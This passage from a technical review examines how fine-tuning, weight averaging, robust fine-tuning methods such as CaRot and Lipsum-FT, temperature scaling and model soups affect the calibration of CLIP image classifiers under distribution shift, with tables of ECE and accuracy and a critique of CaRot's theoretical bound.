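Temperature scaling does not remove the difference. Tu and colleagues fitted temperatures on half of the ImageNet validation set and found that zero-shot CLIP models were still better calibrated than fine-tuned ones of similar accuracy. This held for both ECE and NLL, on ImageNet and on shifted data. Oh and colleagues report that, after temperature scaling, the fine-tuned model had more than twice the zero-shot model's ECE on shifted data. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* also finds the fine-tuned model overconfident on shifted data. The remaining calibration error on such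 data could mean that a temperature fitted on ImageNet transfers poorly to the fine-tuned model, or that the model's confidence has become worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones, but these measurements can't distinguish the two.

### Logit range and logit norm

*Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) examines why training on a task makes CLIP overconfident. It studies lighter forms of adaptation that leave both encoders frozen. Prompt tuning replaces the words of the caption with vectors learned from labelled images. Adapters learn small transformations of the image or caption vectors.

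Earlier work on networks trained from scratch had blamed the norm of the logits, the square root of the sum of their squares. Murugesan and colleagues argue that the range, the largest logit minus the smallest, is a better explanation. Confidence depends only on the gaps between the top logit and the others:

confidence = 1 / Σ_j exp(−(l_top − l_j))

Adding a positive constant to a set of positive logits raises the norm but leaves every gap, and so the confidence, unchanged. Multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 widens the range and every nonzero gap, so confidence rises. Three invented sets of logits show how norm and confidence can move in opposite directions:

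| Logits | Norm | Range | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25, 23, 20 | 39.4 | 5 | 0.88 |
| 15, 13, 10 | 22.2 | 5 | 0.88 |
| 15, 11, 5 | 19.3 | 10 | 0.98 |

The adapted CLIP models showed the same pattern. Where calibration had worsened, the norm had fallen and the range had grown.

This rules out a larger norm as the cause in these models, but range is an imperfect measure too, because it depends on the least likely class, which hardly affects confidence. Logits of 25, 23 and 10 have a range of 15, three times that of the first row, but the confidence is still 0.88. Murugesan and colleagues prove that scaling up all the logits, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature, raises confidence.

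They propose three corrections, all of which use the zero-shot model's logits for the same image as a reference:

- ZS-Norm stretches or shrinks the adapted logits during training so that their minimum and maximum match the zero-shot ones, and computes the loss from the result.
- Penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows as logits move outside the zero-shot range.
- SaLS (sample-adaptive logit scaling) applies the ZS-Norm formula only at test time.

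Since shifting all the logits has no effect on probabilities, SaLS amounts to temperature scaling with a different temperature for each image:

T = range of the adapted logits / range of the zero-shot logits

It needs no labels and cannot change the predicted class.

To test the corrections, Murugesan and colleagues adapted CLIP with 16 labelled ImageNet images per class and measured accuracy and ECE on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-A. Zero-shot ViT-B/16 had an accuracy of 57.2% and an ECE of 4.8%. Each cell below gives accuracy, then ECE, in percent. CoOp is a prompt-tuning method, and the other two are adapters.

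| Method | Uncorrected | ZS-Norm | Penalty | SaLS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoOp | 58.4 / 6.6 | 58.8 / 4.4 | 59.2 / 4.9 | 58.4 / 4.9 |
| TaskRes | 58.0 / 7.5 | 58.4 / 5.7 | 58.3 / 6.7 | 58.0 / 6.2 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 50.6 / 7.8 | 49.7 / 12.5 | 51.6 / 6.4 | 50.6 / 4.4 |

SaLS brought ECE back to about the zero-shot level for CoOp and CLIP-Adapter and about halfway there for TaskRes. ZS-Norm made CLIP-Adapter's ECE considerably worse. The largest improvement in the paper was with another adapter, TIP-Adapter, whose accuracy had fallen to 25.9%. Penalty lowered its ECE by 22 points but also raised its accuracy by 23 points, which could account for the whole fall in ECE without any drop in confidence.

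Shrinking the logit range too far also harms calibration. For CoOp with a ResNet-50 encoder, ECE was 7.8% at the zero-shot range, 24.4% at half that range and 37.7% at a quarter. Any method that shrinks logits, including averaging, can therefore make the model underconfident.

Light adaptation does not always harm calibration. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* found that OpenAI's models stayed well calibrated with CoOp and TIP-Adapter. The two findings roughly agree for CoOp, since an increase of two points in ECE is small, but they are hard to reconcile for TIP-Adapter unless the training settings explain the difference.

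### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer results suggest that excess confidence explains more of the problem than range does. In *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the caption separately for each test image. It uses no labels and lowers the entropy of the model's predictions over altered copies of the image, so it directly rewards greater certainty. On the same four ImageNet variants, it raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 57.2% to 60.7% but also raised its ECE from 5.0% to 11.9%.

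SaLS, which matches the zero-shot model's logit range, lowered that ECE only slightly, to 11.0%. Liang and colleagues then kept the adapted model's predicted class but reported the zero-shot model's confidence, which reduced ECE more than SaLS did. Their full method, CoTS, sets a temperature for each image that brings the adapted model's confidence close to the zero-shot model's on altered copies of that image. This lowered ECE to 5.3%, removing most of the error that adaptation had added, without changing any predictions.

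A faulty reimplementation of SaLS is unlikely to explain this. Murugesan et al. and Liang et al. both report that SaLS lowered the ECE of test-time prompt tuning from 11.3% to 9.3% with a ResNet-50 on eleven other datasets.

*Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the calibration of five prompt-tuning methods on eleven datasets. Mean ECE was 2.8% to 5.9% on the classes used in training and 4.0% to 7.8% on other classes from the same datasets. Under distribution shift it was 4.0% to 4.5%, no worse than the zero-shot figures above, though the figures come from different papers. Carefully regularised prompt tuning seems to harm calibration much less than end-to-end fine-tuning does.

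They also tracked one method, MaPLe, throughout its training on a dataset of car models. At first, accuracy rose and ECE fell. Accuracy on the training classes then levelled off while the logits kept moving away from the zero-shot ones, and ECE rose again. When calibration was poor, the model was mostly overconfident, but at one stage it was underconfident. If end-to-end fine-tuning behaves similarly, the overconfidence of WiSE-FT's fine-tuned endpoint depends on when training stops, and so does any calibration gain measured relative to that endpoint.

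Lv and colleagues based a correction on this observation. It multiplies each image's logits by 1.10·exp(−15z), where z is the mean absolute difference between the fine-tuned and zero-shot logits. Under distribution shift, the correction lowered mean ECE across the five methods from 4.2% to 3.3%. However, z shares a weakness that Murugesan and colleagues identified in the logit norm, because adding a constant to all the fine-tuned logits changes z but not the probabilities. It is still a rough signal of how far training has moved the model. Lv and colleagues describe their evidence from the training run as illustrative rather than causal.

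### What the endpoints' errors predict for the average

Let o0 and o1 be the overconfidence of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, in percentage points. Let g be the amount by which the averaged model's accuracy exceeds the straight line between the endpoints' accuracies, and d the amount by which its mean confidence exceeds the corresponding line for confidence. Then

overconfidence of the average = (1 − α)·o0 + α·o1 + d − g.

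This follows from the definition of overconfidence, so it holds for end-to-end fine-tuning too. In the WiSE-FT experiments with end-to-end fine-tuned ViT-B/16, g was about 7 points on shifted data at α = 0.5. The table shows four hypothetical pairs of endpoints, with g set to that value and d set to zero.

| Zero-shot overconfidence | Fine-tuned overconfidence | Predicted overconfidence of the average |
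| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −7 |
| 0 | +20 | +3 |
| +10 | +20 | +8 |
| −10 | +20 | −2 |

The second row is probably closest to OpenAI's CLIP after ordinary fine-tuning. The average is much less overconfident than the fine-tuned model but still worse calibrated than the zero-shot one. The third row is more likely for a LAION model, and there the average can be better calibrated than both endpoints. Calibration errors of opposite sign largely cancel, as in the last row. But if both endpoints are well calibrated, averaging makes the model underconfident, because accuracy rises and confidence does not. The endpoints therefore need some overconfidence for the average to be well calibrated, a mean of 7 points in this example.

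The weak point of these predictions is d, because the endpoints' ECEs do not determine it. Suppose the mixed model's logits are exactly the average of the endpoints' logits. The mixed model is often less confident than either endpoint when the endpoints predict different classes, but it can be more confident than both when they agree on the top class and differ on the runner-up. For example, logits of (2, 1, −5) and (2, −5, 1) each give a confidence of 0.73, while their average, (2, −2, −2), gives 0.96, even though the range of the logits falls from 7 to 4.

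## Calibration error of interpolated and robustly fine-tuned models on shifted data

Oh and colleagues measured the calibration error of averaged CLIP models. In the final version of their paper (NeurIPS 2024), they compare these models with several methods of robust fine-tuning, which try to preserve accuracy on shifted data during training instead of restoring it afterwards. They also propose one such method, CaRot (calibrated robust fine-tuning), based on a theorem about accuracy and calibration under distribution shift.

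### Robust fine-tuning against the zero-shot model

Oh and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet for 10 epochs and tested it on ImageNet and on the five shifted sets that Wortsman and colleagues used. They computed ECE with bins of equal width (ten of them in an early version of the paper) and averaged it over the five sets. They give no error bars for these experiments, citing the cost of computation. Besides standard fine-tuning, they compared four methods:

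- LP-FT trains only a linear classifier for 5 epochs, then the classifier and image encoder together for 5 more.
- FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain") turns each label into a caption and trains both encoders with CLIP's own pretraining loss.
- Lipsum-FT adds a penalty for changing how similar images are to random strings of text.
- CaRot adds two terms to FLYP's loss.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet ECE | Shifted accuracy (%) | Shifted ECE |
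| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 0.057 | 58.4 | 0.074 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.5 | 0.088 | 57.5 | 0.219 |
| LP-FT | 82.2 | 0.051 | 58.2 | 0.147 |
| FLYP | 82.7 | 0.064 | 59.4 | 0.184 |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.3 | 0.038 | 61.0 | 0.091 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 0.047 | 62.6 | 0.079 |

(LP-FT's shifted accuracy comes from *General Response*, the authors' replies to reviewers of an earlier submission. Those replies also give LP-FT a shifted ECE of 0.194 at the same ImageNet accuracy, so its calibration figures are shaky. Lipsum-FT's shifted accuracy follows from CaRot's stated lead of 1.51 points.)

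Oh and colleagues claim that existing robust methods raise shifted accuracy above the zero-shot model's but worsen its ECE. Every fine-tuned model in the table does have a worse ECE than the zero-shot model, including CaRot, which is worse by 0.005. The accuracy claim holds for FLYP and Lipsum-FT but not for LP-FT, which was slightly less accurate than the zero-shot model. LP-FT, FLYP, Lipsum-FT and CaRot all have better accuracy and ECE than standard fine-tuning.

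Good calibration on ImageNet is a poor predictor of calibration under shift. LP-FT had a lower ECE than the zero-shot model on ImageNet but about twice its ECE on shifted data. CaRot's average ECE was close to the zero-shot model's, but its results varied by dataset. It was better calibrated than the zero-shot model on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet Sketch and worse on ImageNet-A, where its ECE was 0.124 and the zero-shot model's was 0.097.

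The result also depends on model size. With ViT-L/14, CaRot reached 74.1% accuracy on shifted data with an ECE of 0.074, compared with 70.9% and 0.071 for the zero-shot model. With a ResNet-50, it gained only 0.2 points of accuracy over the zero-shot model, while ECE rose from 0.096 to 0.171.

In *Lipsum-FT*, Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) report separate measurements, averaged over five training runs. They also used ViT-B/16 and ImageNet, but left out ObjectNet and trained at a third of the learning rate that Oh and colleagues used for standard fine-tuning. L2SP penalises distance from the zero-shot weights. EMA keeps a moving average of the weights during training, starting from the zero-shot weights. KD trains the model to keep its predicted probabilities close to the zero-shot model's, and CAR-FT does the same for predictions about an image's context, such as whether it is a sketch or a photo.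 The averages over the four shifted sets were calculated for this report.

| Method | Shifted accuracy (%) | Shifted ECE | Shifted NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 59.3 | 0.046 | 1.65 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 57.1 | 0.134 | 1.97 |
| L2SP | 57.3 | 0.131 | 1.96 |
| EMA | 58.0 | 0.120 | 1.87 |
| CAR-FT | 59.4 | 0.112 | 1.79 |
| KD | 59.6 | 0.073 | 1.71 |
| Lipsum-FT | 62.7 | 0.064 | 1.52 |

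Again, every fine-tuned model has a higher mean ECE than the zero-shot model, and only Lipsum-FT is clearly more accurate. Lipsum-FT also has a lower NLL than the zero-shot model, but NLL rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Whether Lipsum-FT appears to give better probabilities than the zero-shot model therefore depends on which of the two metrics is reported.

EMA averages weights, though mostly from successive stages of one training run. It lowered ECE by only 0.014 relative to standard fine-tuning. KD and Lipsum-FT, which constrain the model's outputs, lowered it by 0.061 and 0.070.

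The ECE values in the two papers differ for the same model by more than some of the differences they report between methods. Averaged over the four sets the papers share, the zero-shot model's ECE is 0.046 in Nam and colleagues and 0.073 in Oh and colleagues. For Lipsum-FT the figures are 0.064 and 0.081, although the accuracies agree to the first decimal on every set. CaRot's ECE is 0.012 lower than Lipsum-FT's. This difference is larger than the variation between runs that Nam and colleagues found (a standard deviation of at most 0.004 on any ImageNet test set), but smaller than the gap between the two papers.

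Some lighter methods are better calibrated than the zero-shot model. *M-PFT* (2026) concerns prompt tuning and classes absent from training, a different kind of shift. It reports an average ECE over ten datasets of 4.43% for zero-shot CLIP, 12.63% for CoOp and 3.72% for MMRL.

### Averaged models against both endpoints

Oh and colleagues also took four of their fine-tuned models and averaged each one's weights with the zero-shot weights. Each averaged model was more accurate on shifted data than both the zero-shot model and its fine-tuned counterpart, but none had a lower mean ECE than the zero-shot model.

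| Fine-tuned endpoint | Shifted accuracy (%), endpoint → average | Shifted ECE, endpoint → average | ECE change from fine-tuned | ECE change from zero-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard fine-tuning | 57.5 → 62.4 | 0.219 → 0.121 | −0.098 | +0.047 |
| LP-FT | 58.2 → 61.6 | 0.147 → 0.140 | −0.007 | +0.066 |
| FLYP | 59.4 → 63.4 | 0.184 → 0.153 | −0.031 | +0.079 |
| CaRot | 62.6 → 63.8 | 0.079 → 0.079 | 0.000 | +0.005 |

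Averaging helped more when the fine-tuned endpoint was worse calibrated. For standard fine-tuning, the averaged model's ECE lay between those of the two endpoints on all five shifted sets. For CaRot, averaging did not improve the mean ECE, but on ImageNet-R the averaged model had an ECE of 0.049, below both CaRot (0.058) and the zero-shot model (0.054). An averaged model can therefore be better calibrated than both endpoints, but this table contains few examples.

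Oh and colleagues say they picked the α with the lowest ECE on ImageNet for each method. For FLYP, however, the interpolated model's ECE on ImageNet was 0.077, higher than both FLYP's own 0.064 and the zero-shot model's 0.057. A search over the whole path between the two models would have returned an endpoint. Either the search covered only part of the path, or they chose α on different images from those used for the table.

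The early version of the paper, which fixed α at 0.5, reported an ECE of 0.213 on ImageNet and 0.176 on shifted data. The final version reported 0.071 and 0.121 for what appears to be the same fine-tuned model. Accuracy differs by less than 2 points between the versions, so most of the difference in ECE must come from confidence. If both sets of figures are right, calibration changes quickly along a part of the interpolation path where accuracy barely changes.

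Results in the early version also suggest that part of the average's calibration error on the shifted sets was underconfidence. The average was probably underconfident on ImageNet too, in which case a temperature fitted there would be below 1 and would raise confidence on the shifted sets as well. If the average had been overconfident in every bin on those sets, raising its confidence would have increased ECE, but ECE fell to 0.153.

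A plot of ECE against α would settle much of this, but such plots are rare, even in papers from 2025 and 2026, and one for zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP is hard to find. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) varied α for a pool of CLIP models and tracked accuracy and several indicators of robustness. For models pretrained on two small datasets, whose zero-shot endpoint is weak, accuracy rose all the way to the fine-tuned endpoint. The ECE curve could also have a different shape for these models.

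Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) plot ECE against the mixing coefficient in *BUMP*, but for pairs of networks trained from separate random starting points. They reordered one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging. Accuracy rose slightly near each endpoint, by 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 at a mixing coefficient of 0.1 for networks 16 times the usual width. There, the averaged network's logits were, to a first approximation, a constant multiple of the nearer endpoint's logits. A single temperature should therefore reproduce most of the change in confidence close to an endpoint. It is unknown whether this holds for CLIP or in the middle of the path.

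### Temperature scaling and other calibration metrics

For each model, Oh and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on ImageNet validation images. *General Response* adds a variant intended for shifted data, which fits the temperature on artificially perturbed validation images. Neither procedure uses labels from the five shifted sets. The table gives mean ECE on those sets and includes the averaged models from above for comparison.

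| Model | No temperature | Fitted on ImageNet | Fitted on perturbed ImageNet | Averaged with zero-shot, no temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.144 | |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.219 | 0.126 | 0.082 | 0.121 |
| LP-FT | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.106 | 0.140 |
| FLYP | 0.184 | 0.122 | 0.087 | 0.153 |
| Lipsum-FT | 0.091 | 0.100 | | |
| CaRot | 0.079 | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.079 |

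(The final paper's temperature-scaled row for the zero-shot model repeats FLYP's row digit for digit, which must be a mistake, so the figure above comes from the replies. The column for perturbed images also comes from the replies, where CaRot was an earlier version of the method.)

With a temperature fitted on ImageNet, the zero-shot model is still the best calibrated on shifted data and CaRot is still second, while LP-FT moves ahead of Lipsum-FT. Scaling reduced the gap in ECE between the best and worst fine-tuned models from 0.140 to 0.033. It made CaRot's calibration worse on shifted data but better on ImageNet. The most likely reason is that CaRot is slightly underconfident on ImageNet, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence on shifted images, where it was already too high.

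For standard fine-tuning, scaling the fine-tuned model with a single temperature reduced ECE almost as much as averaging did (to 0.126, against 0.121). For LP-FT and FLYP, it reduced ECE more than averaging did. The final paper reports no temperature-scaled averages, so these comparisons are with unscaled ones. In the early version, the average's ECE after scaling was only 0.010 lower than the fine-tuned model's.

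Fitting the temperature on perturbed images instead of ImageNet images changes the ranking on shifted data. The zero-shot model drops from first to last of the five models tested, and standard fine-tuning comes second, with an ECE of 0.082. Much of the error that remained after ordinary temperature scaling therefore arose because the temperature fitted on ImageNet was too low for the shifted data. The fine-tuned model's confidence was still informative enough for a single temperature to bring its ECE close to that of the zero-shot model without temperature scaling. On ImageNet, however, standard fine-tuning's ECE was higher with the new temperature (0.097) than with the ordinary one (0.046).

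Reviewers had asked for better metrics than ECE, and *General Response* reports two. One of them, adaptive ECE, uses bins with equal numbers of predictions instead of equal widths. On shifted data, it stayed within 0.003 of ordinary ECE for all the models above and left their ranking unchanged, so the choice between these two binning methods does not explain the results.

Class-wise ECE checks the probabilities for each class separately, not just for the predicted one, and averages the errors over classes. Here the ranking did change. Before scaling, CaRot had 0.0108, FLYP 0.0110, LP-FT 0.0114 and the zero-shot model 0.0115, which makes the zero-shot model the worst of the four. After scaling, its class-wise error was 0.0017, while the others stayed between 0.0108 and 0.0121. A temperature that barely moved the zero-shot model's ordinary ECE is unlikely to have cut its class-wise ECE by 85%.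 The rows may not use the same normalisation, and it would be unwise to conclude much from them. (The unscaled row for standard fine-tuning is no help either, because it repeats the scaled one.)

In the replies, Oh and colleagues also describe a test with much less training data, in which they cut ImageNet to 116,000 images, with between 5 and about 1,280 per class. FLYP then had a shifted accuracy of 60.5% and an ECE of 0.093, compared with 59.4% and 0.184 after training on the full 1.28 million images. CaRot's advantage in ECE over FLYP shrank from about 0.1 to 0.005. There seems to be less overconfidence to correct when training is short.

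### How much of the improvement is accuracy

None of these tables gives mean confidence, but if a model is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For standard fine-tuning on shifted data, this gives an estimated 57.5 + 21.9 = 79.4%, and for its average 62.4 + 12.1 = 74.5%. The table below uses this assumption to split the fall in ECE, in percentage points. The split is this report's own calculation from the figures of Oh and colleagues.

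| Comparison | Fall in shifted ECE | Due to higher accuracy | Due to lower confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard fine-tuning → its average | 9.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| FLYP → its average | 3.1 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Standard fine-tuning → Lipsum-FT | 12.7 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Standard fine-tuning → CaRot | 14.0 | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| Standard fine-tuning → same model, temperature fitted on ImageNet | 9.3 | 0 | 9.3 |

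About half of WiSE-FT's improvement in calibration error over standard fine-tuning comes from higher accuracy. When FLYP's weights are averaged with the zero-shot weights, all of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, and the averaged model is, if anything, slightly more confident than FLYP. Most of the improvement from Lipsum-FT and CaRot comes from lower confidence.

The accuracy column does not depend on whether the bins are overconfident or underconfident. The confidence column is less certain, because a well-calibrated model probably has some underconfident bins. On ImageNet-R, for example, averaging raised accuracy from 70.1% to 77.2% and lowered ECE from 0.116 to 0.074. Mean confidence rose by about 3 points if the averaged model is overconfident on that set, but fell by about 12 if it is underconfident. In the second case, the mean fall in confidence over the five sets would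 be 7.9 points instead of 4.9, and the rise in accuracy would account for under 40% of the drop in overconfidence.

### One upper bound for two errors

This kind of split describes the improvement but doesn't explain it. The theorem behind CaRot goes further by relating both accuracy and calibration under shift to the same two quantities, measured on reference data.

Oh and colleagues consider a problem with two classes, y = 0 or 1. Let h(x) be the probability that a model gives to class 1, and let h0 be an ideally calibrated predictor. The calibration error on a distribution D is

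ε_D(h) = E_D[(h(x) − h0(x))²].

Let c(x) be how often class 1 actually occurs among inputs that receive the same prediction as x. The theorem states that, with high probability, two quantities on shifted data are both at most B:

ε_shift(h) ≤ B

E_shift[(h(x) − y)²] + E_shift[c(x)²] − 1 ≤ B

where B = ε_ref(h) + d / σ_min + Δ + (a sampling term).

- ε_ref(h) is the calibration error on a sample of reference data.
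- d is the number of features that the classifier receives.
- σ_min is the smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix on reference data, after rescaling each feature to mean 0 and variance 1. It is close to zero when some features nearly duplicate others.
- Δ is the error on reference and shifted data combined for the one function that does best on both.
- The sampling term shrinks as the reference sample grows.

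Only the first two terms of the sum can be computed from reference data, and CaRot is designed to reduce those. Oh and colleagues treat Δ, which depends on the shifted data, as fixed.

The assumptions are strong. Labels must depend on inputs in the same way in both distributions. Each feature must have the same marginal distribution in both, so only the combinations of features change. Every pair of features must be jointly Gaussian, and h must be a sum of functions of one feature each. The proof also assumes that calibration error is larger on shifted data than on reference data. Oh and colleagues concede that the Gaussian condition need not hold for real networks, but cite theory in which it holds for infinitely wide ones.

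The proof first bounds the shifted calibration error by the sum of the reference error, Δ, and the most that the mean squared disagreement between any two permitted functions can differ from one distribution to the other. It then splits the mean squared error into calibration error and a part that depends on c, which yields the second inequality. Finally, it replaces the largest difference in disagreement with the largest ratio, because an earlier theorem bounds that ratio by d / σ_min.

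This last step makes the bound numerically useless. The disagreements lie between 0 and 1, so their difference can't exceed 1, but the bound on the ratio is never below 1. After rescaling, the d singular values of the covariance matrix add up to d, so the smallest is at most 1 and d / σ_min is at least d. With two features that have a correlation of 0.5, the singular values are 1.5 and 0.5, and d / σ_min is 4. ViT-B/16 produces 512 features, so B is at least 512, while the left-hand sides of both inequalities can never exceed 1. The bound would therefore hold for any classifier, though Oh and colleagues admit only that it "seems quite loose" in high dimensions.

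The first step also has a gap, because it applies the triangle inequality to squared errors, which don't always satisfy it. For predictions of 0, 0.5 and 1, the squared distance from 0 to 1 is 1, but the squared distances from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 add up to only 0.5. Inserting factors of 2 would repair the argument but make the bound even larger.

Even a much tighter bound would not show that better calibration causes better accuracy, or the reverse. The bound limits each error separately and has no term through which one would affect the other. For example, if a new training method lowered the limit on both errors from 0.5 to 0.4, one error could still rise from 0.10 to 0.20 while the other fell from 0.30 to 0.05. The second inequality is weaker still, because it limits the sum of the squared error and E[c²]. E[c²] is high when the predictions sort inputs into groups that belong almost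 entirely to one class. The squared error could rise without changing the sum if E[c²] fell by as much.

To show that the bound is useful in practice, Oh and colleagues trained 111 small networks on synthetic data with 1,000 features, varying the strength of two regularisers. A score that combined σ_min and reference ECE correlated with both errors on shifted data. This supports using the two quantities as indicators, but the regularisers could have affected accuracy and calibration by separate routes, so the correlation doesn't favour a causal link between the two quantities and the errors.

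### From the bound to CaRot's training loss

CaRot's loss has three terms:

loss = contrastive loss + 0.2 · ‖WᵀW − I‖² + 1.5 · distillation loss

The contrastive loss is CLIP's pretraining loss, taken over from FLYP, and doesn't follow from the theorem.

In the second term, W is the last matrix of the image encoder, which projects its output into the space shared with the captions, and I is the identity matrix. The term is zero when the columns of W are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. This discourages the projection from producing nearly duplicate features, and so should raise σ_min. The effect is indirect because σ_min also depends on the features that enter the projection. Oh and colleagues also tried penalising a small σ_min directly, which gave much the same results but took more computation.

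CaRot's distillation loss is meant to reduce calibration error on reference data. The model learns to match the probabilities of a "teacher", a copy whose weights are a moving average of the model's own. Every 500 steps, the teacher's weights become m times their old value plus (1 − m) times the model's current weights, with m rising to 0.9 early in training. The teacher's probabilities are less extreme for images that are hard for it to classify, which gives the model softer targets on those images. CaRot therefore also averages weights, but it averages recent weights from one run instead of those of a zero-shot and a fine-tuned model, and it uses the result to produce training targets.

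Oh and colleagues trained versions with and without each term. They also replaced distillation with label smoothing, which softens the targets equally for every image.

| Loss | ImageNet ECE | Shifted accuracy (%) | Shifted ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive only (FLYP) | 0.064 | 59.4 | 0.184 |
| With the W term | 0.065 | 59.5 | 0.180 |
| With distillation | 0.052 | 62.3 | 0.077 |
| With both (CaRot) | 0.047 | 62.6 | 0.079 |
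| With the W term and label smoothing | 0.048 | 59.6 | 0.126 |

Distillation accounts for nearly all of CaRot's improvement. Adding the W term, which represents the more novel half of the bound, raises accuracy by 0.3 points and makes shifted ECE marginally worse. Both changes come from single runs, so neither is strong evidence of an effect.

The strength of distillation matters more, and varying it also tests whether calibration on reference data controls calibration under shift. Raising the weight of this term from 0 to 1 lowered ECE both on ImageNet (from 0.065 to 0.039) and on the shifted sets (from 0.180 to 0.100). Raising it from 1 to 2 increased ImageNet ECE to 0.063 but lowered shifted ECE further, to 0.078. A model that is somewhat underconfident on reference data may have about the right confidence on harder images. Oh and colleagues chose a weight of 1.5 using σ_min. Had they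 chosen it by ImageNet ECE, as they did for the W term, they would have taken 1.0, and CaRot's shifted ECE of 0.100 would have been higher than Lipsum-FT's 0.091.

Label smoothing provides the paper's most direct evidence on whether better calibration causes higher accuracy under shift. Adding it to the loss cut ECE from 0.065 to 0.048 on ImageNet and from 0.180 to 0.126 on shifted data, but raised shifted accuracy by only 0.1 points. Distillation brought ImageNet ECE to almost the same level and raised shifted accuracy by 3 points. Better calibration on ImageNet therefore does not fully explain the distilled model's higher accuracy.

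## Model soups: calibration of averaged weights against averaged outputs

In Oh and colleagues' test, label smoothing improved calibration but hardly changed accuracy. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found the reverse in *Model soups*, where they fine-tuned one pretrained model many times and averaged the resulting models' weights. This average, which they call a soup, was more accurate than single fine-tuned models but no better calibrated. Averaging the models' outputs improved both accuracy and calibration.

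A soup normally doesn't include the zero-shot model, and the fine-tuned models it averages start from only part of that model. They all start from CLIP's image encoder, but by default their last layer starts from a linear classifier already trained on the task instead of from CLIP's caption vectors. Wortsman and colleagues found similar trends with both ways of initializing the last layer.

### Accuracy of soups

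A uniform soup averages the weights of every model. A greedy soup sorts the models by accuracy on held-out ImageNet images, adds them one at a time, and keeps each one only if the accuracy of the average doesn't fall. The table shows results for 72 CLIP ViT-B/32 models from a random search over learning rate, weight decay, training length, label smoothing and data augmentation. "Shifted" is again the mean over the five shifted sets, and the output averages are averages of logits.

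| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.4 | 47.8 |
| Uniform soup | 80.0 | 51.5 |
| Greedy soup (5 models) | 81.0 | 50.8 |
| Output average | 81.2 | 50.8 |
| Output average, greedy selection | 81.9 | 49.4 |

With ViT-G/14, a much larger model pretrained on labelled images, a greedy soup of 14 models reached 90.94% accuracy on ImageNet and 85.02% on shifted data. The greedy output average reached 90.93% and 84.33%, and the single model that did best on the held-out images reached 90.72% and 84.38%. Output averages tend to do slightly better than soups on ImageNet but slightly worse on shifted data.

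### The calibration experiment

Those 72 models are poorly suited to testing calibration, because settings such as label smoothing change a model's confidence directly. Wortsman and colleagues therefore fine-tuned 20 CLIP ViT-B/32 models with identical hyperparameters and different random seeds. They compared the uniform soup with the output average, using ECE with an equal number of predictions in each bin.

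Averaging weights and averaging outputs both improved accuracy, but only averaging outputs improved calibration. According to the limitations section, soups fail "to substantially improve calibration", which allows for a small gain, but the caption of the appendix figure states without qualification that soups do not improve it. The ECE values appear only as curves in that figure, and the discussion does not separate ImageNet from shifted data. The experiment covers only one model size and one set of hyperparameters, so it is fairly weak evidence for a general rule.

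A separate experiment with two seeds gives a rough idea of the accuracy gain from seeds alone. The two models scored 79.3% and 79.2% on ImageNet and 45.1% each on shifted data, while their soup scored 79.8% and 46.5%. If a model is overconfident in every bin and its accuracy rises by 1.4 points, as it did on the shifted data, while its ECE stays the same, its mean confidence must also rise by 1.4 points. A soup with no calibration benefit can therefore still differ from its ingredients in confidence.

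Under the linear approximation behind Proposition 1 of the WiSE-FT paper, the soup and the output average would coincide. Both gained accuracy here, but their ECEs differed, so the approximation was not good enough for calibration.

Wortsman and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to each model before averaging, and found no effect on accuracy. This is expected because models that differ only in their seed should need almost the same temperature T, and dividing every model's logits by the same T divides their average by T, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. The same holds for a soup if one divides each model's last layer by T before averaging the weights. The experiment therefore gives little information about mixing models whose logits have different scales, as a zero-shot and a fine-tuned model may.

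*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) reports that fitting a temperature to each network separately can improve the calibration of the individual networks, but that this benefit does not transfer to the average of their outputs.

### An approximation for the difference in loss

Wortsman and colleagues also derived a formula for when a soup of two models should beat their output average. Here θ0 and θ1 are any two models with a shared starting point, and α is the share of θ1:

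L_soup − L_out ≈ (α(1 − α) / 2) · ( −L_soup″ + β² · E[Var(Δf)] )

L_soup is the soup's mean cross-entropy loss after multiplying all its logits by β, and L_out is the same for the averaged logits. β is the inverse temperature, 1/T. A positive result means that the output average has the lower loss. The parts work as follows:

- The factor α(1 − α)/2 is zero at the endpoints, where the two averages coincide, and reaches its maximum of 1/8 at α = 0.5.
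- L_soup″ is the second derivative of the soup's loss with respect to α. If the loss is bowl-shaped along the path, L_soup″ is positive and the first term favours the soup.
- Δf is the difference between the two models' logits for an image, with one entry per class. Var(Δf) is the variance of these entries when one draws the class from the soup's own predicted probabilities, after scaling by β. E averages this over images.

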